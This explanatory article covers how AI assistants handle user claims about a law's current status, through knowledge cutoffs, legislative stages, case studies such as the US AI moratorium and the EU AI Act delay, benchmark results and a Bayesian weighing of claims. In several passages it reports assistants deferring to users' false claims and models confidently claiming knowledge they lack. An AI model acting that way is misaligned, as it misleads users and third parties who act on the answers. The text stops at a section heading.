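# How AI assistants should handle user claims about the current status of legislation

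## What a claim about a law's status says, and why an assistant may be out of date

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about the law, and their questions often include a *status claim*, which is a user's statement about where a bill, clause or rule now stands. For example, a user writes that a bill has passed, that the government dropped a clause or that a deadline has moved, and then asks what this means for a business or a job.

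An assistant may be unable to confirm a user's claim about a law's status. Its knowledge comes from text that a developer gathered up to some past date, and the law may have changed since. The claim itself can also be ambiguous, because a word like "passed" can refer to several events that happen months apart. As a result, the assistant can repeat a false claim, contradict a true one, or hedge so heavily that its answer is useless.

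### Where an assistant's knowledge stops

Developers train the language model behind an AI assistant in two phases. During pretraining, a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that it gets better at predicting the text in a very large collection. Post-training then teaches the model to answer questions helpfully. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, describes both phases for its Sonnet 5.5 model and lists its training data, which includes public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models, among other sources. When training ends, the numbers stop changing, so they cannot reflect anything a parliament does afterwards.

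A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Developers publish these dates. The cutoff for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is 30 April 2026, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all four models it compares. A model is already out of date when it is released, and the gap grows for as long as people use it. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for example, at least two months after the June cutoff listed in *Claude Fable 5.1*. Older models can have much earlier cutoffs, such as July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*

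A model's knowledge also doesn't stop sharply at its cutoff date. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes that knowledge as solid on frequent, well-covered topics and thin on anything rare, recent or niche. Researchers whose work was summarised by Ai2, an AI research institute, found that the effective cutoff is often well before the stated one. Both problems affect legislation. A late amendment to one clause is recent and niche, and journalists and law firms will have spent months or years describing the clause as it was before. The training data will usually contain more descriptions of the old version than of the new one, if it includes the new one at all.

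Unless something in the conversation gives today's date, a model also has no sure way of telling whether its training ended last month or last year, or whether a law due to start "in August" has started. Developers can supply the date in a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins. An earlier wording of Anthropic's *System prompts* gave the current date as an example of what Claude's website and mobile apps supply this way. Updates to those prompts do not apply to the Claude API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products, so those companies have to supply the date themselves.

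A system prompt can also tell a model about recent events. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced a passage from the prompt for Claude Opus 5 about a legal episode that occurred after the model's training data ended. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two other models to comply with US export controls. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The prompt lists these dates and instructs Claude to confirm them if a user asks, adding that "it doesn't deny the suspension happened". It also instructs the model to look for newer information when it can search. Anthropic evidently expected that the model might deny the suspension without this note. The note works for one episode, but nobody can write one for every bill in every legislature.

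The general remedy is *retrieval*, which means fetching documents, by web search or from a database, for the model to read before it answers. OpenAI points developers to its built-in search tools as a way to bridge the gap between a model's cutoff and current events. Search helps a great deal, but a retrieved page may be out of date, and a model may still answer wrongly when the page is current. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC compiled from journalists' checks of more than 3,000 assistant answers, includes an example of each error. Copilot stated that NATO had 30 members, accurately citing a 2023 news story that had since gone out of date. ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope even though the page it cited reported his death and his successor. Those assistants are now well over a year old, but better search fixes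 only the first kind of error.

### The stages between a proposal and a binding rule

A status claim is a claim about which stage a measure has reached between proposal and binding rule. There are more stages than people distinguish in everyday speech, and each legal system has its own names for them.

| Stage | United States (Congress) | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | A member introduces a bill | First reading | The Commission publishes a proposal |
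| Passed by one chamber | Vote in the House or the Senate | Third reading in the Commons or the Lords | The Parliament adopts its position |
| Passed by both | House and Senate approve the same text | Commons and Lords agree on the same text | The Parliament and the Council (ministers of the member states) approve the same text |
| Signed or given assent | President's signature, or votes to override a veto | Royal Assent | Signatures of the presidents of the Parliament and the Council |
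| Published | Public law number and official text | Official text of the act | Official Journal |
| In force | On enactment, unless the act sets another date | On assent, on a date in the act, or when ministers make commencement regulations | On the date in the measure, or by default the twentieth day after publication |
| Applicable to a given person | Effective-date and transition clauses | Transitional provisions | "Date of application" and transition clauses |

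A law's status can also change later. In the United States, a judge may block a law's enforcement with an injunction while its text remains unchanged. British courts can quash regulations made by ministers but cannot strike down an act of Parliament, and the EU's Court of Justice can suspend or annul EU measures. A later law may amend an earlier one or repeal all or part of it. Sometimes no law addresses the question. The EBU toolkit records that Perplexity described surrogacy as banned in the Czech Republic, where the law neither permits nor prohibits it.

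The word "passed" causes the most trouble because it can mean either that one chamber approved a bill or that the bill became law. The AI for Main Street Act, a bill in the US Congress, passed the House by 395 votes to 14. According to wtfvote.us' *AI for Main Street Act*, a third-party copy of the congressional record, the Senate then received the bill and referred it to a committee. A user who writes that the act "passed" after the House vote is right about the House. But if they then ask what small businesses must now do differently, they have wrongly taken "passed" to mean "became law". Answering only "yes" or only "no" to the claim that the act passed would therefore misinform some users.

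"In force" has a similar problem in Britain, where an act can receive Royal Assent long before most of its provisions bind anyone. EU law explicitly separates entry into force, when a regulation becomes part of the law, from application, when people must start obeying particular articles. Even a rule that applies in general may not apply to someone covered by a transition clause. So a full answer about status often needs an *as-of date*, the date for which the law must be established. This is often the date of the events, which may differ from the date of the question.

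### A clause removed while its bill went on

In mid-2025 the US Congress was working on a large tax and spending package, H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The clause was narrower by the time of the decisive vote. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Senate's version would only have stopped states that regulate AI from drawing on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then agreed on a still weaker version, but Axios (2025) reported that Blackburn dropped the deal and moved to remove the language. The operative text of the draft amendment on a U.S. Senate website is "Strike section 40012."

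On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the AI moratorium from the budget reconciliation bill. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), a copy of the congressional entry, lists this as record vote 363, with the same count as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the Senate passed the bill 51–50 the same day, with the vice president breaking the tie, the House accepted the amended text 218–214 on 3 July, and President Trump signed it on 4 July.

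The moratorium did not become law, but a user who knows that the bill once contained it and that the bill was enacted could honestly conclude that it did. Someone who remembers only the 99–1 vote may instead believe that the Senate rejected the whole package. A model can make the same mistakes if its training data includes many articles from June 2025 about "the AI moratorium in the bill" and few from July. Checking that H.R. 1 became law would not help, because the claim is about section 40012.

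### A clause rewritten late

British employees have long needed two years' service before they can bring an ordinary claim for unfair dismissal. The government's Employment Rights Bill originally proposed to protect them from the first day of a job. In the fourteen months after the bill was published, debate and U-turns changed this to a six-month qualifying period, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2025). Moorepay's *The Employment Rights Act 2025* reports that the bill cleared the House of Lords on 16 December 2025 and received Royal Assent on 18 December.

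For most of the bill's life, an accurate article about it would have described a day-one right. A model with a cutoff in the summer of 2025 could repeat that description accurately and still be wrong about the act. The title doesn't show the difference, since little in it changed except "Bill" to "Act".

Royal assent also didn't settle when the new rule would apply. Wilsons' *The Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), a law firm's note of 5 January, described the measure as "in force" but gave 1 January 2027 as the start of the six-month rule. Some of the act did take effect immediately. Peninsula, an employment consultancy, noted that the rules on minimum service levels during strikes ceased to apply on 18 December 2025. But Taylor Wessing (2026) expected the act to come into force in stages over two years, with many provisions first requiring secondary regulations. Ashurst wrote that the unfair-dismissal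 package still needed commencement regulations.

The qualifying period that applies to an employee depends on the day the job ends. Brightmine's *Reduction in unfair dismissal qualifying period from two years to six months* explains that the shorter period covers terminations that take effect on or after 1 January 2027, so people hired from 1 July 2026 gain protection after six months. Someone who started work in January 2026 and loses the job on 15 December 2026 has about eleven months' service, needs two years, and cannot bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. If the job ends on 15 January 2027 instead, the same person has about twelve months' service and needs only six. In early December 2026, nearly a year after Royal Assent, the statement "you only need six months now" is therefore still false, and it becomes true on 1 January 2027.

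### A start date moved

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk. Apart from outright bans, its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used in areas such as recruitment, education or policing (listed in Annex III), and others because they form part of a regulated product (Annex I). The original act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), entered into force on 1 August 2024 but was to apply in stages. It set 2 August 2026 as the general date of application and 2 August 2027 as the date for some later provisions.

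The technical standards that companies needed for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the Commission's package of changes to 19 November 2025. The rest of the chronology comes from the official text of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The last column of the table shows whether the sentence "the deadline was delayed" is true of the binding date for high-risk systems under Annex III.

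| Date | Event | "The deadline was delayed" |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes a postponement | False |
| 16 June 2026 | The Parliament adopts its position | False |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council approves the text | False |
| 8 July 2026 | The presidents sign | False |
| 24 July 2026 | The Official Journal publishes the regulation | False for three more days |
| 27 July 2026 | The regulation enters into force | True |

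The sentence became true six days before the old deadline. If publication had slipped by a week, the high-risk duties would have started to apply on 2 August as first planned. Compliance Kit's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)*, a vendor's page, correctly stated on 2 May that negotiations were continuing and that 2 August 2026 was still the binding date.

Many people would have heard that the deadline had already changed. Ekonomichna Pravda's *Щось пішло не так. Перше у світі регулювання штучного інтелекту відтерміновують*, a Ukrainian business article online by 8 June, had a description that treated the postponement to December 2027 as done before the Parliament had even voted. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) appeared on the day of the Council's approval. Its headline was fair, since no vote remained, but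 a reader could still take it to mean that the law had changed. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's note from the following day, explained that the law had yet to be published and would enter into force three days after publication. Someone writing on 1 July would have been correct to say "the EU has voted to delay the deadline" but not yet correct to say "the deadline is now December 2027", a difference that is easy to miss in a hurried message.

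The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market before its date comes under the act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is still misleading to say "the AI Act was delayed" without specifying the high-risk duties. Steptoe, another law firm, stressed that the amendment did not suspend duties that already applied and left the general start of the transparency rules at 2 August 2026. The amendment also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and these bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

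Official pages can also contain errors. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, gives the correct current start dates but says that the Council and the Parliament adopted the amendment on 29 May 2026. The Official Journal, which is the authentic record, gives 16 June and 29 June.

The published data cutoffs all fall before the delay was published. GPT-6 Astra's data stops on 30 April 2026, when the delay was only a proposal. The current Claude models' data stops in June, around the time of the votes. Claude Haiku 4.5's data stops in July 2025, before the Commission made its proposal. Without search or a note in the system prompt, each of these models could reasonably treat 2 August 2026 as the binding date, but a user who says today that the high-risk deadline has moved would be right.

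### False acceptance and false denial

An assistant commits a *false acceptance* when it accepts a false status claim, even if it never says the claim is correct. For example, if a user asks which state AI laws survive "now that the moratorium is law", an assistant that starts sorting the laws into those that survive and those that don't has accepted the claim. An assistant commits a *false denial* when it rejects a true status claim, for instance by telling a user in September 2026 that the high-risk duties began in August when the user has correctly said they did not.

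An assistant can easily reduce either error by making more of the other. One that defers to every user never makes a false denial, while one that trusts only its training data will reject most false claims about recent events along with most of the true ones. A single accuracy score can hide this trade-off. If nine in ten of the claims in a test are true, an assistant that agrees with every claim scores 90 per cent despite accepting all the false ones.

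When an assistant accepts a false claim about a law, it first harms the user who acts on the answer. Suppose that in May 2026 a company selling recruitment software asked for a new compliance plan "now that the deadline is December 2027", and the assistant drafted one. The company would have stopped preparing for a deadline that still applied. The law did change in time, but if it hadn't, the company would have been in breach, and job applicants who never spoke to the assistant would have been screened without the safeguards the act requires. In the British case, a worker dismissed in December 2026 after eight months might believe the six-month rule has started. If the assistant doesn't correct this, the worker might refuse a settlement and pursue a claim that a tribunal will reject.

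A false denial misleads people who had the law right. If the same worker is dismissed in late January 2027 and mentions the new six-month rule, an assistant with an older cutoff may say that the period is two years. Employment claims have short time limits, so a worker who believes the answer may let a good claim lapse. An employer who gets the same answer may dismiss someone thinking there is no risk, although the act, according to Ashurst, also abolishes the cap on compensation at that time.

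## Judging how likely the claim is before looking it up

An assistant can estimate how likely a status claim is to be true before looking anything up. The estimate depends on whether the event falls after the model's knowledge cutoff and on how often claims of that kind turn out to be true. If the developer has not given the model a search tool, the assistant has only this estimate to go on. An assistant that can search can still use it to decide how hard to look and how much weight to give a single web page.

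### Whether a model can tell that a claim is beyond its knowledge

A model could compare the date in the claim with its published cutoff, but the cutoff is only a rough guide. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 models to find when their knowledge of the news actually ended. The team collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions from them. They then selected by hand the 1,713 questions whose answers nobody could have predicted before the event, about seven for each week. Each model had to answer every question or write "I don't know". A second model scored the answers from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and an algorithm searched the scores for changepoints, dates when the average suddenly falls.

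| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Last changepoint | Abstentions after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | June 2024 | 99% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | January 2025 | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

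Newer models have since overtaken all of these. In the five shown, the last drop in accuracy came between one and ten months before the cutoff date stated by the developer. Claude Sonnet 4 also had an earlier drop, in February 2023, when its average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93, so its knowledge had started to decline nearly two years before it ended. Asking the model for its cutoff did not help much, since GPT-OSS-120B gave a cutoff two years too early.

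After the last changepoint, the models declined to answer between 13 and 99 per cent of the questions. Gemma 3 4B declined least often. It tried to answer 87 per cent of the questions from that period, although its training data probably contained little about the events, and its average score for the period was 0.14 out of 2.

Those questions were openly about news, which strongly suggests that the answer may be recent. Questions about law often contain no such hint. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for action. That figure is the European Union's limit under rules from February 2024, two months after the model's stated cutoff. The model cited older, less protective American thresholds without noting that they might be out of date.

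Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, compared what models know with what they say they know, using 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In one prompt, they asked the model to pick the right value from a short list. In another, they asked it to pick a value together with a statement that it knew the answer or was guessing. For the accuracy score, they dropped facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. This left 1,340 facts, on which random guessing would score about 27 per cent.

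GPT-5 picked the right value for 76 per cent of the facts but claimed to know only 38 per cent, and it was right on 61 per cent of those it said it did not know. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it went on claiming knowledge until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters longer. A user who asked it about late 2022 would often have got a confident answer that was no better than a guess.

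*LLMLagBench* placed the last changepoint of the same Llama model in September 2023, more than two years later than this. The dates probably differ because the two tests used different kinds of fact, and the model was trained on plenty of news from 2022 but did not retain the monthly statistics. Legislation probably includes both kinds. A famous act gets wide coverage, while the start date of one of its clauses is more like a statistic. In the economic data, the closest match to legislation is interest-rate decisions, which are public and widely reported. For those decisions, the gap between claimed and actual knowledge was at most 16 percentage points for the four larger models, compared with 54 points for GPT-5 on share prices.

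A model's statements about its own knowledge are still somewhat useful. GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of almost every fact from after its knowledge cutoff, and Llama-3.3-70B did so for 78 per cent of the facts from after its own. But GPT-5 also disclaimed knowledge of 46 per cent of the facts from before its cutoff, so it was only about twice as likely to disclaim a later fact as an earlier one.

A model can learn about a change in training and still answer as if it had not happened. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. Many models that had learned about the reform still used the old administrative units when a question did not mention it. For units that the reform had merged into others, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer in at least 89 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5 were among the four that did so less often, and including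 the current date in the system prompt improved their answers further. Models were also more likely to use the newer information when the question named the reform. This is mildly encouraging for status claims, because a user who says "the act has passed" names the event, which can help the model retrieve what it learned about the passage instead of repeating its usual description of the bill.

### Why the last months before a cutoff are thin

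People go on writing about a law for years after it passes. News stories appear in the first week, and compliance guides, court rulings and passing mentions in articles on other subjects come later. If the training data ends a month after the vote, it contains only the news stories. Web crawls add to the imbalance because a crawl from March 2026 collects whatever is online that month, most of which is older. Pęzik and colleagues report that earlier research traced early effective cutoffs to outdated pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and to failures in removing duplicates.

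That earlier research measured a model's effective cutoff differently, by taking versions of the same documents from successive months and finding which month's version the model predicts best. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) repeated this measurement for five more models and also tested small open models on 18 facts that change on a regular schedule. The answers to that test did not point to any single "current" year.

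A model's knowledge can also extend past its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that this may be by a few months, partly because some developers' dates cover only pretraining and they collect newer data afterwards. For example, *LLMLagBench* found GPT-3.5's last changepoint about seven months after its declared cutoff. A sensible assistant would therefore treat its cutoff as a range from perhaps a year before the published date to a few months after it. Within that range, its memory of a bill may be a stage or two behind.

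### The calculation

When a claim falls in that band or beyond it, the model has to combine what it remembers about the bill with the fact that a user says something has happened since. Bayes' rule gives the way to do this:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(user says it | true) / P(user says it | false)

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50 per cent is odds of 1 and 95 per cent is odds of 19. The prior is the estimate before the user said anything. The fraction at the end, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more often users would make the claim if it were true than if it were false. Suppose 40 in 100 users who ask about a bill would say it had become law if it had, and 2 in 100 would say so if it had not. The ratio is then 20. This number is only illustrative, and the right one varies a good deal from case to case.

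A bill that had only been introduced when the model's knowledge ended might have a prior of 3 per cent. The prior odds are 0.03 / 0.97, or about 0.031. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 0.62, a probability of about 38 per cent. A bill that both chambers had passed and that was waiting for a signature might have a prior of 95 per cent. Its odds rise from 19 to 380, a probability of about 99.7 per cent.

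The assistant should therefore judge the same sentence from the same user very differently in these two cases. The first claim is still more likely false than true, but flatly denying it would be wrong more than one time in three. The second is almost certainly true, even though the model has no record of a signature.

The model's lack of any memory of an event is also evidence, with its own likelihood ratio. If a user says that a famous bill became law two years before the training cutoff and the model has no memory of it, that is strong evidence against the claim, because the training data would very probably have covered such a law. A ratio of 1 to 20 for the missing memory would entirely cancel the user's word. If the supposed event came after the cutoff, the model would have no memory of it whether or not the claim was true, so the ratio is 1 and the missing memory is not evidence. For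 the last months before the cutoff, which the training data covers sparsely, the ratio is somewhere between these two. Many false denials probably come from treating a missing memory of a recent event as if the event were old.

### How often bills become law

Most bills fail, at least in the United States. The 118th Congress (2023–24) enacted 274 laws, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress. Rogers (2025), writing for the bill-tracking company BillTrack50, counted 19,316 measures introduced in the same period, so about 1.4 per cent became law. Rogers gives a success rate of 3.3 per cent because he counts 636 bills that "passed", far more than became law. A model that mistook this for the enactment rate would more than double its prior probability that a bill became law.

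The current Congress may enact an even smaller share of its measures. TribLive, a Pennsylvania news site, used data from the tracker GovTrack to project more than 23,000 measures and about 130 laws for the full two years, so under 1 per cent would become law. GovTrack cautions that Congress enacts more of its laws late in a session.

A bill's chance of becoming law rises sharply as it advances. Partway through the 113th Congress (2013–14), TIME reported that 9.9 per cent of bills had cleared committee and 1.37 per cent had become law, or roughly one in seven of those that cleared committee. Presidents rarely veto the bills that reach them. POLITICO Pro's *Government Productivity* counts 10 vetoes in Donald Trump's first term and 12 each for Barack Obama and George W. Bush. Congress enacted 443 laws in the first two years of that Trump term. Even if he had issued all ten vetoes in those two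 years, about 98 per cent of the bills that reached him would have become law, so the 95 per cent in the example above is a little low.

In Britain, a bill's chances of becoming law depend most on who sponsors it. Private members' bills come from individual members rather than the government. McKee, in *Are private members' bills the best way to decide difficult issues?*, reports that only 110 of more than 2,500 such bills became law between 2010 and 2024, but describes government bills as virtually guaranteed to pass. The Institute for Government, the think tank that published her article, found that once private members' bills had a second reading and a committee date in their first house, more than half became law.

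This does not hold in every parliament with a similar system. *Unfinished Business*, a review of Canadian practice, found that only about half of the 40 government bills in the 2020–21 session received royal assent, which was normal for recent parliaments where the government lacked a majority.

| Last thing the model remembers | Chance that the bill becomes law | After a user says it has (ratio 20) |
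|---|---|---|
| US bill introduced | 1.4% | 22% |
| US bill out of committee | about 14% | about 76% |
| US bill passed by both chambers | about 98% | 99.9% |
| UK private member's bill introduced | 4% | 48% |
| UK private member's bill with a committee date | over 50% | over 95% |
| Canadian government bill, minority parliament | about 50% | about 95% |

The last column assumes that enough time has passed for the bill to finish its journey.

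### Users do not ask about random bills

These rates cover all bills, most of which attract no attention. The bills people ask an assistant about are far more likely to have advanced. The U.S. Senate's *Commonly Searched for Legislation (119th Congress)* (2026) gives a rough idea of the difference. The list of 20 November has 56 entries for bills, not counting resolutions, which do not become law in the same way. Of these, 18 had become law, and another 13 are spending bills for which the list refers readers to a larger bill on the same subject. Spending bills are unusual because Congress has to pass something every year, but the result is similar without them. Of the 20 entries unrelated to budgets, 9 had become law, or 45 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent of bills in general.

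Website traffic shows the same mixture. Three of the five most-viewed bills for the week of 25 January are now law (Library of Congress, 2026). But people also look up bills that have stalled or died. The Treat and Reduce Obesity Act of 2023, which expired when the previous Congress ended, ranked third on the Library's list for the week of 15 February. Southwest Ledger's *Obesity-related bill receives most views of proposed congressional measures* reports that it ranked first in the week of 28 June.

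For a bill that a user names, a prior of 20 or 40 per cent is therefore easier to defend than 1 per cent, unless the model remembers that the bill was obscure or had died. If the assistant raises the prior because people tend to mention bills that pass, it should not also raise the likelihood ratio for the same reason.

An assistant can also misjudge a claim by equating a measure with a single bill. The Fulcrum points out that Congress often bundles many bills into one large act, so counts of enacted bills miss much of what became law. A user can be right that a measure passed even if the bill with that title never left committee.

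### Why a popular mistake weakens the user's word

The likelihood ratio falls when many people share the same false belief. McKee reports that Kim Leadbeater, the MP who sponsored Britain's assisted dying bill, said many members of the public thought it was already law when it had only finished its Commons stages. The bill still had to pass the Lords, and it ran out of time.

Applying the rates mechanically would have given a badly wrong estimate here. Between 2010 and 2024, 110 private members' bills became law and only 15 fell in the second house after a second reading. This suggests a prior of almost 90 per cent for a bill that had reached the Lords, and a likelihood ratio of 20 would have raised it above 99 per cent. The prior was too high because most successful private members' bills are narrow and many are in effect government bills, whereas this one was long and fiercely contested.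 The ratio was too high because so many people wrongly thought the bill was law that hearing it from a user was weak evidence. A prior of 50 per cent and a ratio of 2 give an estimate of 67 per cent, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the bill was not law.

The same applies to the EU's postponement of its AI rules during the weeks when news reports already treated it as done. More generally, the ratio is low just after a vote that sounds final but isn't.

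### Time, details, documents and motives

**Time since the cutoff.** The prior should be the chance that the event has happened by now, which is the chance that it ever happens multiplied by the share of such events that would have happened already. The Hansard Society, which studies the UK Parliament, found that only 22 of the 51 government bills presented since May 2022 had received Royal Assent a year later. Nearly all government bills pass in the end, but at that point the prior for "it is law" was 43 per cent, and a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise it to about 94 per cent. More time stops raising the prior once a deadline has passed. A US bill still pending when a Congress ends lapses, so after the current Congress closes on 3 January 2027, further time won't make it more likely that the bill passed.

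A bill's known timetable is a better guide to whether it has passed than the average for bills in general. For example, a model whose data ends on 30 April 2026 would know the EU's postponement of its high-risk AI duties only as a proposal, but it would also know that the postponement had little point unless it became law before the old deadline of 2 August. Suppose the model estimates a 2 per cent chance that this happens by 10 May and an 80 per cent chance that it happens by September. If users are 20 times as likely to say "the deadline has moved" when it is true as when it is false, hearing the claim raises the probability to 29 per cent in May and almost 99 per cent in September. The claim was false in May and true in September. The assistant needs today's date to make this estimate.

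Specific details make a claim more likely to be true, because people who are mistaken about a law rarely have its public law number or the day of Royal Assent. If such a detail is five times as common with true claims as with false ones, the ratio rises from 20 to 100, and the estimate for the bill with a 3 per cent prior rises from 38 to about 76 per cent. But a detail supports only the event it describes, so the exact House vote on the AI for Main Street Act is no evidence about what the Senate did. A bill number adds little if the bill has had one since it was introduced. Details are also easy to invent, and a user may have copied them in good faith from another chatbot.

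If an honest user pastes the official text of an act, with its number and date of assent, that is much better evidence than a sentence written from memory. The remaining doubt is mostly about what the document is. A press release about a vote, a committee's draft and an act that has since been amended can all look official, but each supports a different claim about the law's status.

**A motive to mislead.** Some requests are acceptable only if the claim is true, such as a request for help with something that a law prohibited until its supposed repeal. A user making such a request has a reason to make the claim even if it is false, whereas most people asking about a filing deadline gain nothing by lying about it. In the earlier illustration, 2 in 100 users made the claim when it was false. If another 6 in 100 would now make it deliberately, the ratio falls from 20 to 5, and the probability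 of a claim with even prior odds falls from 95 to 83 per cent. For a bill that only needed a signature, the probability changes by less than one percentage point. A possible motive to lie therefore matters most when the assistant's own information is weakest.

### Weighing memory against supplied text

Pham and Tran (2026) make a general version of this argument in *Don't Pick a Winner*. They argue that when a model's memory disagrees with a text it is given, no fixed rule such as "trust the text" or "trust memory" can be right in every case. The model needs a prior for how often the text is right, along with evidence about each source.

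In their proof, π is the share of cases in which the text is right. A fixed rule has an average score of S(1) when the text is right and S(0) when it is wrong, so its overall score is πS(1) + (1 − π)S(0), a straight line in π. A decision-maker who knows π can choose the best rule for that value, so the best possible score is a curve that bends upwards and never lies below any of the lines. For example, suppose an assistant earns 1 point for a correct answer about a status claim and loses 1 for a wrong one. An assistant that always agrees averages 0.8 when 90 per cent of claims are true and −0.8 when 10 per cent are. One that always denies has the opposite scores. An assistant that knows which situation it is in can agree in the first and deny in the second, so it averages 0.8 in both.

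Pham and Tran tested this by asking the same factual questions with four versions of an accompanying text: one with correct facts, one with a fact missing, one with a false fact, and one with both the true and the false fact. They scored each method as the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With the model Qwen3.5-35B, methods that relied on the text or let the model choose scored between 64 and 72 when the text was right and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. Two methods that put the model's memory first avoided most of that loss but scored only 40 and 1 when the text was right. Their system first has the model write down what it has in memory, then weighs this against the text with an adjustable prior. It scored 45.3 over all four conditions, against 29.4 for the best alternative.

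They also found that the size of a disagreement between a model and a text does not show which is right. One method, AdaCAD, gives the text more weight the more it changes the model's prediction. When the text was false, the measured change was about the same whether the model's own answer had been right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). Similarly, how unlikely a status claim seems to a model does not show whether the claim is false, because a true report of a vote after the model's training cutoff can seem as unlikely as an invented one.

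The argument has an exception for statutes, regulations and news, which covers most of the subject here. Pham and Tran note that the text is usually newer and more authoritative in these cases, and they advise setting its prior at 0.9 or higher. In their test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, Qwen was wrong 60 per cent of the time without any text. Their system, which mixes this memory with the text, scored 2.0 at a prior of 0.25 and 8.8 at 0.99, while simply reading the text scored 11.4. The system also lost 16 points on questions about organisations, such as who runs or owns a company, when the text was right, because it sometimes used an out-of-date memory instead.

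The 0.9 prior is for text from a statute book or a similar source, not for a user's one-line claim that a newly introduced bill has passed. For a bare claim, the model has to base its prior on the bill's last known stage and how long ago that was. For the pasted text of an act, 0.9 is a reasonable start, and the model's memory of the older law should rarely outweigh it.

### Whether models can do this reliably

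Any current model can do the multiplication, but the inputs may be wrong. A model that misjudges its own knowledge may also misjudge a prior or make up a likelihood ratio to support its initial answer. *Don't Pick a Winner* does not settle whether language models can weigh evidence reliably, because it used a small separate classifier for that step. When the language model drew its own conclusion from the same notes, the score with Qwen fell from 45.3 to 35.6.

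Even the classifier's numbers were unreliable on unfamiliar material. With Llama-3.1-8B on a set of web documents, most of which the test's designers had altered, the classifier's average confidence was 49 per cent for answers that were right 18 per cent of the time. Correcting the prior still moved the estimates in the right direction, and Pham and Tran show that in their formula a higher prior always raises the probability of the text's answer. But on the housing questions, Llama's score got worse as the prior rose, because the model already had trouble giving yes-or-no answers and a higher prior made it give more bad ones.

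The ratio doesn't need to be precise, though. If it is anywhere from 5 to 50, the claim about the bill that awaited a signature ends up between 99.0 and 99.9 per cent likely to be true, and the assistant should treat it the same way throughout that range. The claim about the newly introduced bill ends up between 13 and 61 per cent likely, and across almost all of that range the assistant shouldn't assert that it is true or false. *Don't Pick a Winner* similarly found that any prior between 0.1 and 0.5 gave nearly the same overall score, and it suggests just three settings: 0.25 for unverified text, 0.5 for mostly reliable text and 0.9 or more for curated text.

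Models also seem able to express rough levels of confidence that rise with their accuracy. When the same system passed the model its notes with a confidence phrase attached, Qwen's statements from memory were right 80 per cent of the time with "I am confident", 42 per cent with "I believe" and 28 per cent with "not sure". However, two-thirds of its answers had no such phrase.

A coarse version of the calculation could therefore use four levels (unlikely, open, likely and nearly certain). The starting level depends on the bill's last stage in the model's memory, adjusted for the time since. A bill that had only been introduced starts at unlikely, one that had cleared committee starts at open, and one that needed only a signature starts at likely. A user's plain statement raises the claim one level, about the same effect as a ratio of 20. An official document, or a detail that fits only the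 claimed event, raises it one more. If the claim is a common misunderstanding, or the user gains from it, the statement alone doesn't raise the level. Having no memory of the event lowers the level only if the event would have happened well before the cutoff and been widely reported.

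## When to search, and which records settle the question

An assistant that can search the web can look up a status claim instead of relying on its own estimate of whether the claim is true. But it has to decide to search, and assistants often decide badly. The page it finds may also be out of date.

### ChatGPT and the capture of Maduro

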